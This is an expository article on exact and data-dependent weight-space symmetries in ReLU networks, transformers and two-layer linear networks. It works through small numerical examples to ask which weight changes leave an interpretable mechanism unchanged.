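# Exact weight-space symmetries and data-dependent degeneracy: which weight changes leave a neural network's mechanism alone

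## Three ways to change a network's weights without changing what is observed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It passes an input, such as a picture or text converted to numbers, through layers of simple units called neurons and returns an output, such as a label for the picture or a guess at the next word. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by its input weights, adds the products together with a constant called its bias (which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Readout weights carry the activation to the next layer or directly to the output.

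Developers collect examples with known correct answers, called the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the loss, which is the network's average error on those examples. This produces weights that work, but no explanation of how they work. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find that explanation by reverse engineering the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from behavioural study, in which a researcher gives the network a finite set of test inputs and looks only at the outputs. Mechanistic researchers examine the activations and weights in between.

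Anyone reverse engineering a network has to know which weight changes are idle, meaning that they make no difference to the result. Two networks with different weights may share one explanation if the difference is idle, but otherwise each needs its own. Within a single network, a bias of −2 that could just as well have been +1 is poor evidence about how the network gets its answers. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a central obstacle to reverse engineering, because many weights in a network take no part in its computation and can obscure the structure of those that do. One of its examples is the attention head, a component of the transformer architecture behind present language models. Two of the weight matrices in a head affect the output only through their product, so any other pair with the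 same product would do, and neither matrix means much by itself. When many weight settings give the same result by some stated standard, the network is called degenerate, and most of the difficulty lies in specifying that standard.

### A network with three neurons

A very small network is enough to show the main cases. It has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(x − 2) + 5·ReLU(x − 10)

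All three input weights are 1. The biases are 0, −2 and −10, and the readout weights are 3, 0 and 5. The data are the inputs x = 1, 2 and 4, which give outputs of 3, 6 and 12. None of these inputs exceeds 10, so the third neuron's activation is zero on all of them. The second neuron has an activation of 2 at x = 4, but its readout weight is 0, so it adds nothing to the output. At x = 12, which is not in the data, the first neuron contributes 36 and the third contributes 10, so the output is 46.

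Someone who read only the weights might describe a rule with thresholds at 0, 2 and 10. The function bends only at 0 and 10, and on the data it equals 3x.

### What stays fixed, and for which inputs

Definitions of a harmless weight change differ in which quantity must stay the same and on which inputs, as Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. The quantity can be the activations, the output or the average loss, and the inputs can be every possible input, a dataset or a single input. Below, θ denotes the original weights, θ′ the changed weights, and h(x; θ) the list of hidden activations that the weights θ produce on input x.

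Doubling the first neuron's input weight from 1 to 2 and halving its readout weight from 3 to 1.5 leaves the network's output unchanged. At x = 4, the neuron's activation rises from 4 to 8, but its contribution to the output is still 12, since 3 × 4 = 1.5 × 8. The two changes cancel at every input because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x). Swapping two neurons, together with all the weights attached to them, also leaves the output unchanged, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms does not matter.

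Both of these operations do change the activations. The doubled neuron produces 8 instead of 4, and swapping the first two neurons turns (4, 2, 0) into (2, 4, 0). "Unchanged" therefore has to mean unchanged except for order and units, as a column of lengths is when it is converted from metres to centimetres. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give the exact form. For a ReLU layer, the activations h become P·D·h, where the matrix D multiplies each neuron's activation by a positive number and P reorders the neurons. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of P·D undoes the change. The multipliers have to be positive because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently: ReLU(−4) is 0, whereas −ReLU(4) is −4.

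An activation-preserving change is then one for which some such P and D exist, with

h(x; θ′) = P·D·h(x; θ) and f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ), for every x.

(A network with several hidden layers needs a P and a D for each.) The second condition doesn't follow from the first. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved for two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinearity, that the same hidden activity can support different functions. This is possible in the three-neuron network because the readout weights come after the hidden activations, so they can take any values without changing those activations.

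Dropping the condition on the activations leaves the function-preserving change:

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ), for every x.

Changing the second neuron's bias from −2 to +1, for example, changes its activations on the three data points from 0, 0, 2 to 2, 3, 5. A change of units can't do this, because no multiple of 0 is 2. Yet the network's output stays the same for every input, because the neuron's readout weight is still zero.

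Next, restrict the inputs. A data-preserving change on a set X satisfies

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ), for every x in X,

with no promise about other inputs. Change the third neuron's readout weight from 5 to −7. At x = 1, 2 and 4 that weight multiplies zero, so the outputs remain 3, 6 and 12. At x = 12 the third neuron now contributes −14 instead of 10, and f(12) falls from 46 to 22. The hidden activations offer no warning either, since they are what they were on every input, including 12.

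The set X can be as small as a single input, and the smaller it is, the more weight changes leave the network's output on X unchanged. For example, raising the second neuron's readout weight from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output at x = 1 or x = 2, where that neuron outputs zero, but it changes f(4) from 12 to 14. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same thing happens in larger networks, where a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on some input has no effect downstream for that input, and that a network appears never to use all of its weights at once.

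The weakest standard looks only at the loss. With y for the correct answer to x, ℓ for the error measure and n for the number of examples, a loss-preserving change satisfies

(1/n)·Σ ℓ(f(x; θ′), y) = (1/n)·Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y), summed over the dataset.

If the correct answers at x = 1, 2 and 4 were 2, 9 and 16, the network's outputs of 3, 6 and 12 would have squared errors of 1, 9 and 16. Raising the first neuron's readout weight from 3 to 5 changes the outputs to 5, 10 and 20, and the squared errors to 9, 1 and 16. Every output changes, but the mean squared error stays the same.

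| Change | Hidden activations at x = 4 | Outputs at x = 1, 2, 4 | f(12) | Strictest description that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | 3, 6, 12 | 46 | – |
| First neuron: input weight 1 → 2, readout 3 → 1.5 | 8, 2, 0 | 3, 6, 12 | 46 | activation-preserving |
| Second neuron: bias −2 → +1 | 4, 5, 0 | 3, 6, 12 | 46 | function-preserving |
| Third neuron: readout 5 → −7 | 4, 2, 0 | 3, 6, 12 | 22 | data-preserving |
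| First neuron: readout 3 → 5 | 4, 2, 0 | 5, 10, 20 | 70 | loss-preserving, if the correct answers are 2, 9, 16 |

### Which kinds imply which

Each of the four kinds of change is a special case of the next. An activation-preserving change is function-preserving by definition. A function-preserving change is data-preserving on any dataset, and a data-preserving change does not alter the loss on its dataset, since the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs. The converses are all false, and the last three rows of the table give counterexamples.

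A weight change that preserves a network's outputs on a dataset also preserves them on every subset, but one that preserves the average loss can still change the loss on a subset. In the example above, the average squared error over the three inputs stays the same, but the squared error at x = 1 rises from 1 to 9.

The bottom two kinds merge only when the network fits the data perfectly. If the correct answers had been 3, 6 and 12, for example, the squared error would be zero, and only a network with those same outputs could match it. Bushnaq and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that when the fit is imperfect, weight settings with equal loss may compute quite different functions. They therefore prefer a "behavioral loss" that compares the changed network with the original one rather than with the correct answers.

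This ordering follows the definitions that Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, set out in a survey of the field, though the vocabulary there differs and the differences can mislead. The survey deals in symmetries, and a symmetry is more than a single change from θ to θ′. It is a rule that applies to every weight setting, and it belongs to a group, a family of transformations that one can chain together and undo. Writing g·θ for the result of applying the transformation g to the weights θ, the survey's strictest notion, functional symmetry, is

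f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x), for every g in the group, every θ and every x.

Multiplying a neuron's input weight and bias by some positive number and dividing its readout weight by the same number is such a rule. Another is to add t to the second neuron's bias when its readout weight is zero, and otherwise do nothing. This rule is discontinuous and rather contrived, but the definition requires only that transformations chain properly and leave the network's function unchanged. Functional symmetry, which other writers often call exact symmetry, thus covers both activation-preserving and function-preserving changes, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether the hidden activity stays the same. The definition also doesn't settle whether the known rules account for every function-preserving change, which depends on the architecture.

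For data-dependent symmetry, Zhao and colleagues let the rule consult a batch of inputs X before it acts, and ask that the outputs stay the same on that batch:

f(g·(θ, X), x) = f(θ, x), for every x in X.

The rule "add t to the third neuron's readout weight if that neuron is silent on all of X" qualifies, and with t = −12 it changes the weight from 5 to −7. The dependence on X is essential. If the batch contained x = 12, where the neuron is active, the same rule would leave the weight unchanged. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same authors, formalizes this dependence by assigning each batch its own group action. It also proves that a symmetry for batches of one size yields a symmetry for every smaller size.

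The remaining definitions concern the loss and averages. Loss symmetry in the survey means that the error on each example stays the same, for every example, even where the output moves. The survey's illustration is a linear network whose loss depends only on the inner products between pairs of outputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes each of them and leaves every inner product as it was. Distribution symmetry is looser again, and keeps only an average over inputs drawn from a distribution 𝒟:

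E[F(g·θ, x)] = E[F(θ, x)], with x drawn from 𝒟,

where F may be the loss or some other quantity. A loss-preserving change, which lets errors on individual examples trade places, corresponds to a distribution symmetry of the loss, with the dataset as the distribution. It does not in general correspond to what the survey calls loss symmetry, which would have forbidden the exchange of 1 and 9 in the example. In the survey's ordering, functional symmetry implies both the data-dependent and the distribution kind, and a symmetry of the network's output implies the matching symmetry of its loss.

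How much room these definitions leave for changing the weights depends on the weights' current values. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) counts the independent directions in weight space along which a small step changes the function. In one network with seven weights, the count is five at some settings and two at others.

We can count directions the same way for the three-neuron network, which has nine weights. Over all inputs, five directions change the function and four are idle: one rescales the first neuron, one rescales the third, and the other two move the second neuron's input weight and its bias. Over the data, only three directions matter, because there are only three outputs to change. The other six are idle, since all three of the third neuron's weights can change without affecting those outputs. At x = 4 alone, one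 direction matters and eight are idle. In general, the number of directions that matter on a batch cannot exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs per input. If a network has more weights than that product, some directions must be idle on the training data, whatever the network has learned. So a weight change that leaves the training outputs alone is rather weak evidence that the weight is unimportant.

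### What counts as the mechanism

All of this concerns what an observer can see, but interpretability researchers want to know the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the weights turn an input into an output. This is a working definition, and the literature does not offer a much sharper one. Barez and colleagues use the word for the organisation of activations, units of representation and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) take no strong view of what a mechanism is, beyond its being what the network uses to get from input to hidden activations to output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. This loose usage leaves open how finely to distinguish mechanisms, and therefore when two weight settings carry out the same steps.

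A definition of a network's mechanism can easily be too fine or too coarse. Grigsby and colleagues distinguish a network's "marked" function, which keeps the whole formula with its particular weights, from its "unmarked" function, which is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. If the mechanism is the marked function, then doubling one weight and halving another creates a new mechanism. That seems far too strict, like saying that a recipe changes when someone rewrites it in ounces. If the mechanism is the unmarked function, the word is no longer useful, because any two networks with the same outputs would share a mechanism however differently they reached them, and studying behaviour would in principle be enough. A useful definition presumably lies somewhere between the two.

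Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that a mechanistic interpretation should survive any disturbance to components that have no causal effect on the behaviour in question. By that standard, the interpretation should survive moving the second neuron's bias from −2 to +1, since nothing downstream depends on that neuron. But a researcher who compares networks by their hidden activity would record a difference, and that difference could later affect the output. If further training moved the second readout weight away from zero, the neuron would contribute to the output only at x = 4 in the network with a bias of −2, but at all three data points in the network with a bias of +1.

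The change from 5 to −7 is harder to classify, because Sun and Toneva assess behaviour relative to a task, which they define as a chosen set of inputs. If the task is x = 1, 2 and 4, the third neuron's readout weight can take any value without affecting the output. If the task also includes x = 12, the same change moves the output for that input from 46 to 22. Whether the change affects behaviour on the task therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chose. A satisfactory account of mechanism would have to explain whether that choice legitimately defines what is being studied or leaves out part of the mechanism. It would also have to say which of the three changes alters the mechanism, if the first rescales a neuron, the second shifts a bias that has no effect downstream, and the third flips the sign of a readout weight that has no effect on the data used.

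## Permutation and rescaling in ReLU networks and transformers

The swapping and rescaling that left the three-neuron network's output alone work in every ReLU network, at every setting of its weights, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Take one hidden layer with weight matrix W and biases b, followed by readout weights V and an output bias c:

f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx + b) + c.

Let D be a diagonal matrix that holds one positive number per neuron. Since ReLU(Dz) = D·ReLU(z), one can multiply W and b by D and replace V with VD⁻¹:

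VD⁻¹·ReLU(DWx + Db) = VD⁻¹D·ReLU(Wx + b) = V·ReLU(Wx + b).

Reordering works the same way, with a permutation matrix P in place of D. ReLU applies the same function to every neuron, so ReLU(Pz) = P·ReLU(z), and VP⁻¹ restores the original order. Both arguments hold for any hidden layer of a deep network, because neither depends on the layer's position. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) extends them to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. In these networks, the symmetries rescale or reorder whole channels instead of single neurons.

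Permutation requires only that all the neurons in a layer apply the same function. Rescaling fails for tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, because doubling its input does not double its output. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and readout weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten tanh neurons therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion, all of them isolated points. A layer of ten ReLU neurons has 10! orderings, each with a continuous ten-dimensional family of rescalings.

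Under the earlier definitions, the sign flip is function-preserving but not activation-preserving. It turns an activation of 0.8 into −0.8, and an activation-preserving change may multiply units only by positive numbers. Yet the flip seems no more substantial than recording depth below sea level instead of height above it.

### Attention heads

Transformers have a much larger exact symmetry. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers, and attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens m and n is the dot product of m's query and n's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values in those proportions and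 multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O.

Now pick any invertible matrix M, replace W_Q with W_Q·M, and replace W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The score stays the same, because M meets its own inverse in the middle:

x_m·W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ·x_nᵀ = x_m·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·x_nᵀ.

Suppose a query is (3, 1) and a key is (2, 4), which gives a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. One choice of M adds the second query component to the first, and its inverse subtracts the first key component from the second. The query becomes (4, 1), the key becomes (2, 2), and the score is still 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. The same M turns another token's query of (0, 1) into (1, 1). No reordering and rescaling of the components could produce both new queries, so M mixes the components.

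The same method works between W_V and W_O, with a separate matrix. In a head whose queries and values have 64 components, a common size, each inserted matrix contains 4,096 freely adjustable numbers, compared with one for a ReLU neuron.

Interpretability researchers treat all of this freedom as irrelevant to the mechanism. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the attention head using only two products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices. This let them compute the attention pattern "without referring to keys and queries". They note that running a model this way would be very inefficient, so the separate matrices exist for efficiency. McCormick (2025) also merges each pair and names the merged matrices by function, as the pattern projection and the message projection.

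Inserting M is function-preserving but not activation-preserving, if the components of queries, keys and values count as activations. Even the strictest standard that interpretability researchers apply to transformers therefore ignores some internal changes. It holds the attention pattern and the head's output fixed. Ignoring changes to individual query components is reasonable because no nonlinearity acts on them separately, whereas a ReLU neuron has its own threshold, which distinguishes it from any mixture of neurons. But the standard depends on a decision about which internal quantities count as steps in the computation, and anyone who accepts that decision cannot also hold that every change in hidden activity is a change of mechanism.

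Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating every matrix that interacts with this stream would rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour, though their argument sets aside the normalization steps between layers. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the rotation preserves behaviour exactly with RMSNorm, a common kind of normalization, but that LayerNorm, another kind, requires rewriting the weights first.

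Rotary positional encoding, used in many recent language models, removes some of this freedom. It encodes the distance between two tokens by inserting a rotation between query and key. The score becomes x_m·W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ·x_nᵀ, where R depends on the distance m − n. Because R now sits between M and its inverse, they generally no longer cancel. In the example above, a quarter-turn between the tokens gives a score of −10 with the original query and key but −6 with the altered pair.

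A matrix applied to the queries and keys remains a symmetry only if it commutes with the rotations R. Because R splits the components into pairs and rotates each pair by its own angle, such a matrix can only rotate each pair and scale it uniformly. Tran and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional weights, no other symmetry remains between queries and keys. In a head with 64 components, this reduces the free parameters of the query-key symmetry from 4,096 to 64, while the value-output symmetry keeps all 4,096.

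In a rotary model, two heads can have the same product W_Q·W_Kᵀ and still attend differently. Interpreting how a head attends therefore requires W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ for every distance.

### When there are no other symmetries

Deng and colleagues proved that every quasianalytic map of the whole weight space that preserves a ReLU network's function is a combination of positive rescalings and permutations. A quasianalytic map is, roughly, one so smooth that its behaviour in one small neighbourhood determines it everywhere. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

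The smoothness condition excludes discontinuous rules, such as the earlier one that shifts a neuron's bias only when its readout weight is zero. But an interpreter has to explain one particular network, and that network may well have a zero readout weight.

A network's weights are identifiable if the function it computes, known on every possible input, determines them up to the standard symmetries. Deng and colleagues recount that Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that the function of a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights up to permutation and sign flips. A network is minimal if no smaller one computes the same function, which excludes duplicate neurons and neurons with zero readout weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) attributes conditions for tanh networks more generally to Charles Fefferman in 1994.

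ReLU networks are harder, because a neuron's weights don't affect the output while it is inactive. But the function bends where a neuron switches on or off. With one input, these bends are at points, such as 0 and 10 in the three-neuron network. With more inputs, they lie along lines or surfaces. A first-layer neuron's surface is flat, while a second-layer neuron's surface has a kink wherever it crosses a first-layer surface, because one of its inputs changes slope there. The kinks therefore indicate which neuron comes first and how the two connect.

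David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this into a method for reconstructing a network's weights in 2020. Their theorem has three conditions, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, restate:

- The surfaces cross cleanly, so that in a plane, for instance, no three of them meet at one point.
- For every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the two surfaces cross somewhere.
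- Every switch of a neuron shows up as a change of slope in the output, at least in the part of the input space that the method uses.

Grillo and Montúfar argue that the theorem guarantees less than it seems to. It compares a network only with others that also satisfy the conditions, so it doesn't exclude an equivalent network that violates them. It also leaves open the direction in which each neuron in the last hidden layer faces. This ambiguity can be real, as a small identity shows:

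ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1.

The two sides are equal for every x, even though at x = 0.5 both neurons on the left are active and both on the right are inactive.

Grillo and Montúfar then proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weight space with positive volume where all settings are identifiable. Their result doesn't restrict the weight settings these are compared against. Earlier theorems required hidden layers at least as wide as the input, or layers that never widen. How much of weight space the identifiable region fills is still unknown.

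### Hidden symmetries

Outside that region, a network can have further idle directions, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick call hidden symmetries. They describe four ways in which these arise:

- A neuron may be silent on every input. Neurons beyond the first hidden layer receive only activations that are zero or positive, so one with negative input weights and a negative bias can never switch on, and small changes to those weights do nothing.
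- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together. The weight between them is then idle, because at any input either the first neuron sends zero or the second one outputs zero regardless.
- A later ReLU may flatten detail that earlier layers built up, which erases the effect of the weights that produced the detail.
- The activations of a layer may all lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane within a three-dimensional space. A neuron in the next layer can then tilt its threshold surface about the line where it meets that plane without changing its output.

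Three of these changes leave every activation unchanged. The silent neuron stays silent, and the two neurons that never coincide and the neuron with the tilted surface give the same outputs as before. Permutation and rescaling are therefore not the only changes that preserve activations, and a researcher who recorded all hidden activity on every possible input could not detect the others. Only the flattened detail can change hidden activity.

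Testing for hidden symmetries directly is impractical, so Grigsby and colleagues (2023) used functional dimension, the number of independent weight directions that change the function. It is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling gives each hidden neuron one direction that leaves the function unchanged. The three-neuron network has a functional dimension of five, one below its limit of 9 − 3 = 6, because the second neuron's readout weight is zero.

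They generated 5,000 random weight settings for each architecture, using a standard initialization method. For each setting, they computed how the output at many random inputs responds to each weight and counted the independent responses. In networks with three hidden layers, all as wide as the input, 25% of settings reached the limit at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares at the same widths were 1%, 3% and 5%.

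Depth therefore makes hidden symmetries more common, but the effect of width is less clear. When Grigsby and colleagues held the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks at the limit fell slightly instead of rising. They suggest that surfaces are more likely to cross in a space with more dimensions, so the number of inputs would matter as well as the number of neurons. They extrapolate that networks with many inputs and wide layers reach the limit with probability near 1, but the widest network they tested had 15 neurons per layer.

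A finite sample of inputs can miss a weight direction that affects the output only in a small region of input space, so the true shares at the limit may be higher. But functional dimension measures only continuous freedom, so an isolated point elsewhere in weight space could still compute the same function as a network at the limit. All the networks were untrained. Interpretability researchers would most like to know how functional dimension changes during training, which Grigsby and colleagues left for future work.

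Grillo and Montúfar proved that hidden symmetries can exist even when no neuron is superfluous, unlike in Sussmann's case. In networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last of them and at least two neurons or values in every other layer, they found a region of weight space where every neuron is needed but the weights are still not identifiable. Their construction includes two neurons that are active on every input. ReLU leaves the values of these two neurons unchanged, so they behave like a linear layer, and one can insert an invertible 2 × 2 matrix and its inverse between their input and readout weights, as in an attention head. This mixes their activations without changing the network's function.

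Even the order of the steps can differ between networks that compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar give a function of two inputs, min{0, max{x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂}}, which bends along three rays from a single point. They give three networks that compute it, and in each one a different ray comes from the first layer while the other two come from the second. Such cases require exceptional weights, but someone who wanted to know what the first layer contributes could hardly call these networks the same mechanism.

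Mathematicians have a complete list of the symmetries of networks with a single hidden layer, including symmetries other than permutation and rescaling. Work on deeper networks continues, for example in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026).

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran et al., 2024) showed that, without rotary encoding, the only symmetries of a single transformer attention layer are reordering the heads and inserting invertible matrices. The result requires that each weight matrix have full rank and that no two heads share the same query-key product. Randomly chosen weights satisfy both conditions with probability 1, but this does not guarantee that trained weights do. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

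### What removing exact symmetries achieves

Removing these symmetries shows an interpreter which numbers describe the function and which depend on an arbitrary choice of units. In the three-neuron network, rescaling can change the first neuron's readout weight from 3 to 1.5, but its threshold stays at 0 and it still adds a slope of 3. In an attention head, the matrix products play the same role as this threshold and slope.

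It also makes networks easier to compare. Tran and colleagues took six-layer image and text transformers, reset the first attention layer, and retrained only that layer from different starting points. They then moved in a straight line through weight space from one result to another and measured the barrier, the amount by which the loss rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends. Reordering the heads to match left between 62% and 91% of the original barrier, on average, depending on the dataset and positional encoding. Once they also chose the best matrices to insert within each head, about 7% to 12% remained. Most of the apparent distance between the two layers was thus a difference of coordinates. (A low barrier shows similar loss, which is weaker than showing the same function.)

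The same approach failed when Tran and colleagues retrained whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103. Those models may really differ, or the matching procedure may have missed a better alignment or a symmetry nobody has catalogued. The researchers say there is no general way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

Exact symmetries also account for only a small part of the weights. In a layer of neurons with 1,000 inputs each, rescaling removes about one degree of freedom per thousand weights. In a standard attention layer with 12 heads and no rotary encoding, the inserted matrices account for about 4% of the layer's weights. If a large share of a trained network's weights is idle, most of it must be explained by hidden symmetries or by changes that are harmless only on particular inputs.

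If a ReLU network is identifiable, every weight change that preserves its function is a permutation or a rescaling, so its architecture offers only one mechanism for computing that function. But two networks compute the same function only if their outputs match on every possible input, including inputs unlike anything they will ever receive, and no practical test can establish that a large trained network is identifiable.

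## Two-layer linear networks with the same function and different hidden activity

No one has a complete list of the weight settings that compute a given function in a deep ReLU network. Two-layer linear networks are simple enough that Braun and colleagues could write down every setting that fits the training data as well as possible. Such a network has no biases and no ReLU. It multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations h = W₁x, then multiplies h by the readout weights W₂ to get the output. The single matrix W₂W₁ would give the same output, but the two-layer network still has hidden activations that a researcher can record.

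The analysis assumes squared error and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Every local minimum of the loss is then a global minimum. A "solution" is any pair of weight matrices that achieves the minimum loss, regardless of how it was found. All solutions give the same outputs on the training data, so moving from one to another is always at least data-preserving.

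### One hidden neuron and one training example

The smallest case has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output. Call the input weights a and b and the readout weight c:

f(x₁, x₂) = c·(a·x₁ + b·x₂).

The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. The output for this input is c·a, so the weights are a solution whenever c·a = 1. The weight b multiplies zero, so it can take any value.

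That leaves two ways to move among the solutions. The first is to raise a from 1 to 4 and lower c from 1 to ¼, which raises the hidden activation on the training input from 1 to 4 but keeps the output at 1. The second is to change b, say from 0 to 3. This changes neither the hidden activation nor the output on the training input, but with c = 1 it raises the output on the unseen input (0, 1) from 0 to 3.

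The two moves interact. If b is already 3, multiplying a by 4 and dividing c by 4 lowers the output at (0, 1) from 3 to 0.75. These changes preserve the function on every input only if b is zero or is also multiplied by 4, and the second case is the neuron rescaling described earlier.

### Relevant, irrelevant and unobserved directions

Larger networks have one further kind of freedom, which takes a third input and a second hidden neuron to show. Let the training inputs be (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1, 0) with target 0. The first input is then observed and relevant. The second is observed but irrelevant, because it varies in the data and the best prediction does not depend on it. The third is unobserved. (In general these are directions in input space, which may combine several inputs.)

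A simple solution has hidden activations (x₁, 0) and readout weights (1, 0). Another has hidden activations (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and readout weights (1, −1), so the readout subtracts x₂ from the first activation. Both networks output x₁ on every input. The second solution would be impossible with a single hidden neuron, because any x₂ in that neuron's activity would also reach the output.

The general formula of Braun and colleagues has a free term for each of these possibilities:

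W₁ = Q√S·Vᵀ + Γ₁P_i + Γ₂P_u

W₂ = U√S·Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

The training data determine U, S and V. They come from the smallest linear map that fits the data, and give its output directions, its strengths and its input directions. P_i and P_u pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input, and H is the table of hidden activations on the training data. The remaining terms work as follows:

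- Q writes the relevant directions into the hidden layer, and Q⁺ in the readout undoes it. Q can be any matrix with independent columns. In the smallest case it is the number a, and Q⁺ is 1/a.
- Γ₁ sends irrelevant directions into the hidden layer. Where they land on hidden directions that Q also uses, Ψ cancels them. The readout weight of −1 in the example is Ψ at work.
- Γ₂ sends unobserved directions into the hidden layer, like the free weight b.
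- Γ₃ reads from hidden directions that no training input activates.

Γ₁ cannot be chosen entirely freely. If an irrelevant signal reaches those shared directions, the hidden layer must carry a copy of it elsewhere for the readout to subtract. Braun and colleagues state this condition as an inequality between the ranks of two matrices. The inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because if one irrelevant input reached only the shared directions and another reached only the rest, the ranks would match but nothing would cancel.

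On the training inputs X, the hidden activity is

H = Q√S·VᵀX + Γ₁P_iX.

Only Q and Γ₁ change the hidden activity that a researcher would record on the training data. Γ₂ and Γ₃ make a difference only on unseen inputs, and Γ₃ does so only if Γ₂ maps part of such an input into the hidden directions that Γ₃ acts on.

As in attention heads, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ preserves the function on every input, for any invertible matrix M. But this does not connect all the solutions. No M turns the plain network into the cancelling one, because the plain network's hidden activations are x₁ and 0, and no linear combination of them contains x₂.

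### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues classify the solutions by what they minimize besides the training error, and ask which classes determine the representational similarity matrix, HᵀH. Its entries are the dot products between the hidden activations for each pair of training inputs. In the smallest case, its only entry is a².

| Class | Also minimizes | Smallest case (c·a = 1 throughout) | One function on all inputs? | One similarity matrix? |
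|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | b free | no | no |
| Least-squares | size of W₂W₁ | b = 0 | yes | no |
| Minimum representation norm | size of hidden activations plus readout weights | a = c = ±1, b free | no | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | size of all weights | a = c = ±1, b = 0 | yes | yes |

"Size" means the sum of squares. The least-squares class determines what the network does with unobserved directions but leaves Q and Γ₁ nearly as free as before. The two minimum-norm classes remove Γ₁ and restrict Q. With c = 1/a, the sum a² + c² is smallest when a and c are equal in absolute value. In a larger network the same balance must hold along every hidden direction, and it determines the hidden activity up to a rotation or reflection. Rotating or reflecting all the activation vectors together doesn't change their dot products, so the similarity matrix is unique.

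Braun and colleagues call hidden activity task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which input weights the network happens to have. Preserving this matrix is a different standard from preserving activations in the sense defined earlier. Rescaling one neuron is activation-preserving but usually alters the matrix, whereas a rotation mixes neurons but preserves the matrix.

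### The elephant in the hidden layer

To show how much freedom the task-agnostic classes allow, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a tree. Each input is a random vector of 16 numbers, and each target lists the branches the item belongs to, so the target for a pea has a 1 for alive, plant and vegetable and a 0 for animal. The networks have 16 hidden neurons and 31 outputs.

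Braun and colleagues found a least-squares solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant when plotted as a grid of neurons against items. Its similarity matrix is also highly structured, but the structure is unrelated to the tree. In a minimum-representation-norm solution, the activations look like noise, yet the similarity matrix shows the hierarchy, with higher similarity for items that are closer in the tree. The similarity matrix of the minimum-weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with accidental resemblances between the random inputs, so it preserves the hierarchy only weakly, as they note in a shorter version of the paper.

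The 16 items are random vectors of 16 numbers, so they span the input space, and these networks agree on every possible input. The hidden activity can therefore show an elephant in one network and a family tree in another, even though both compute the same function.

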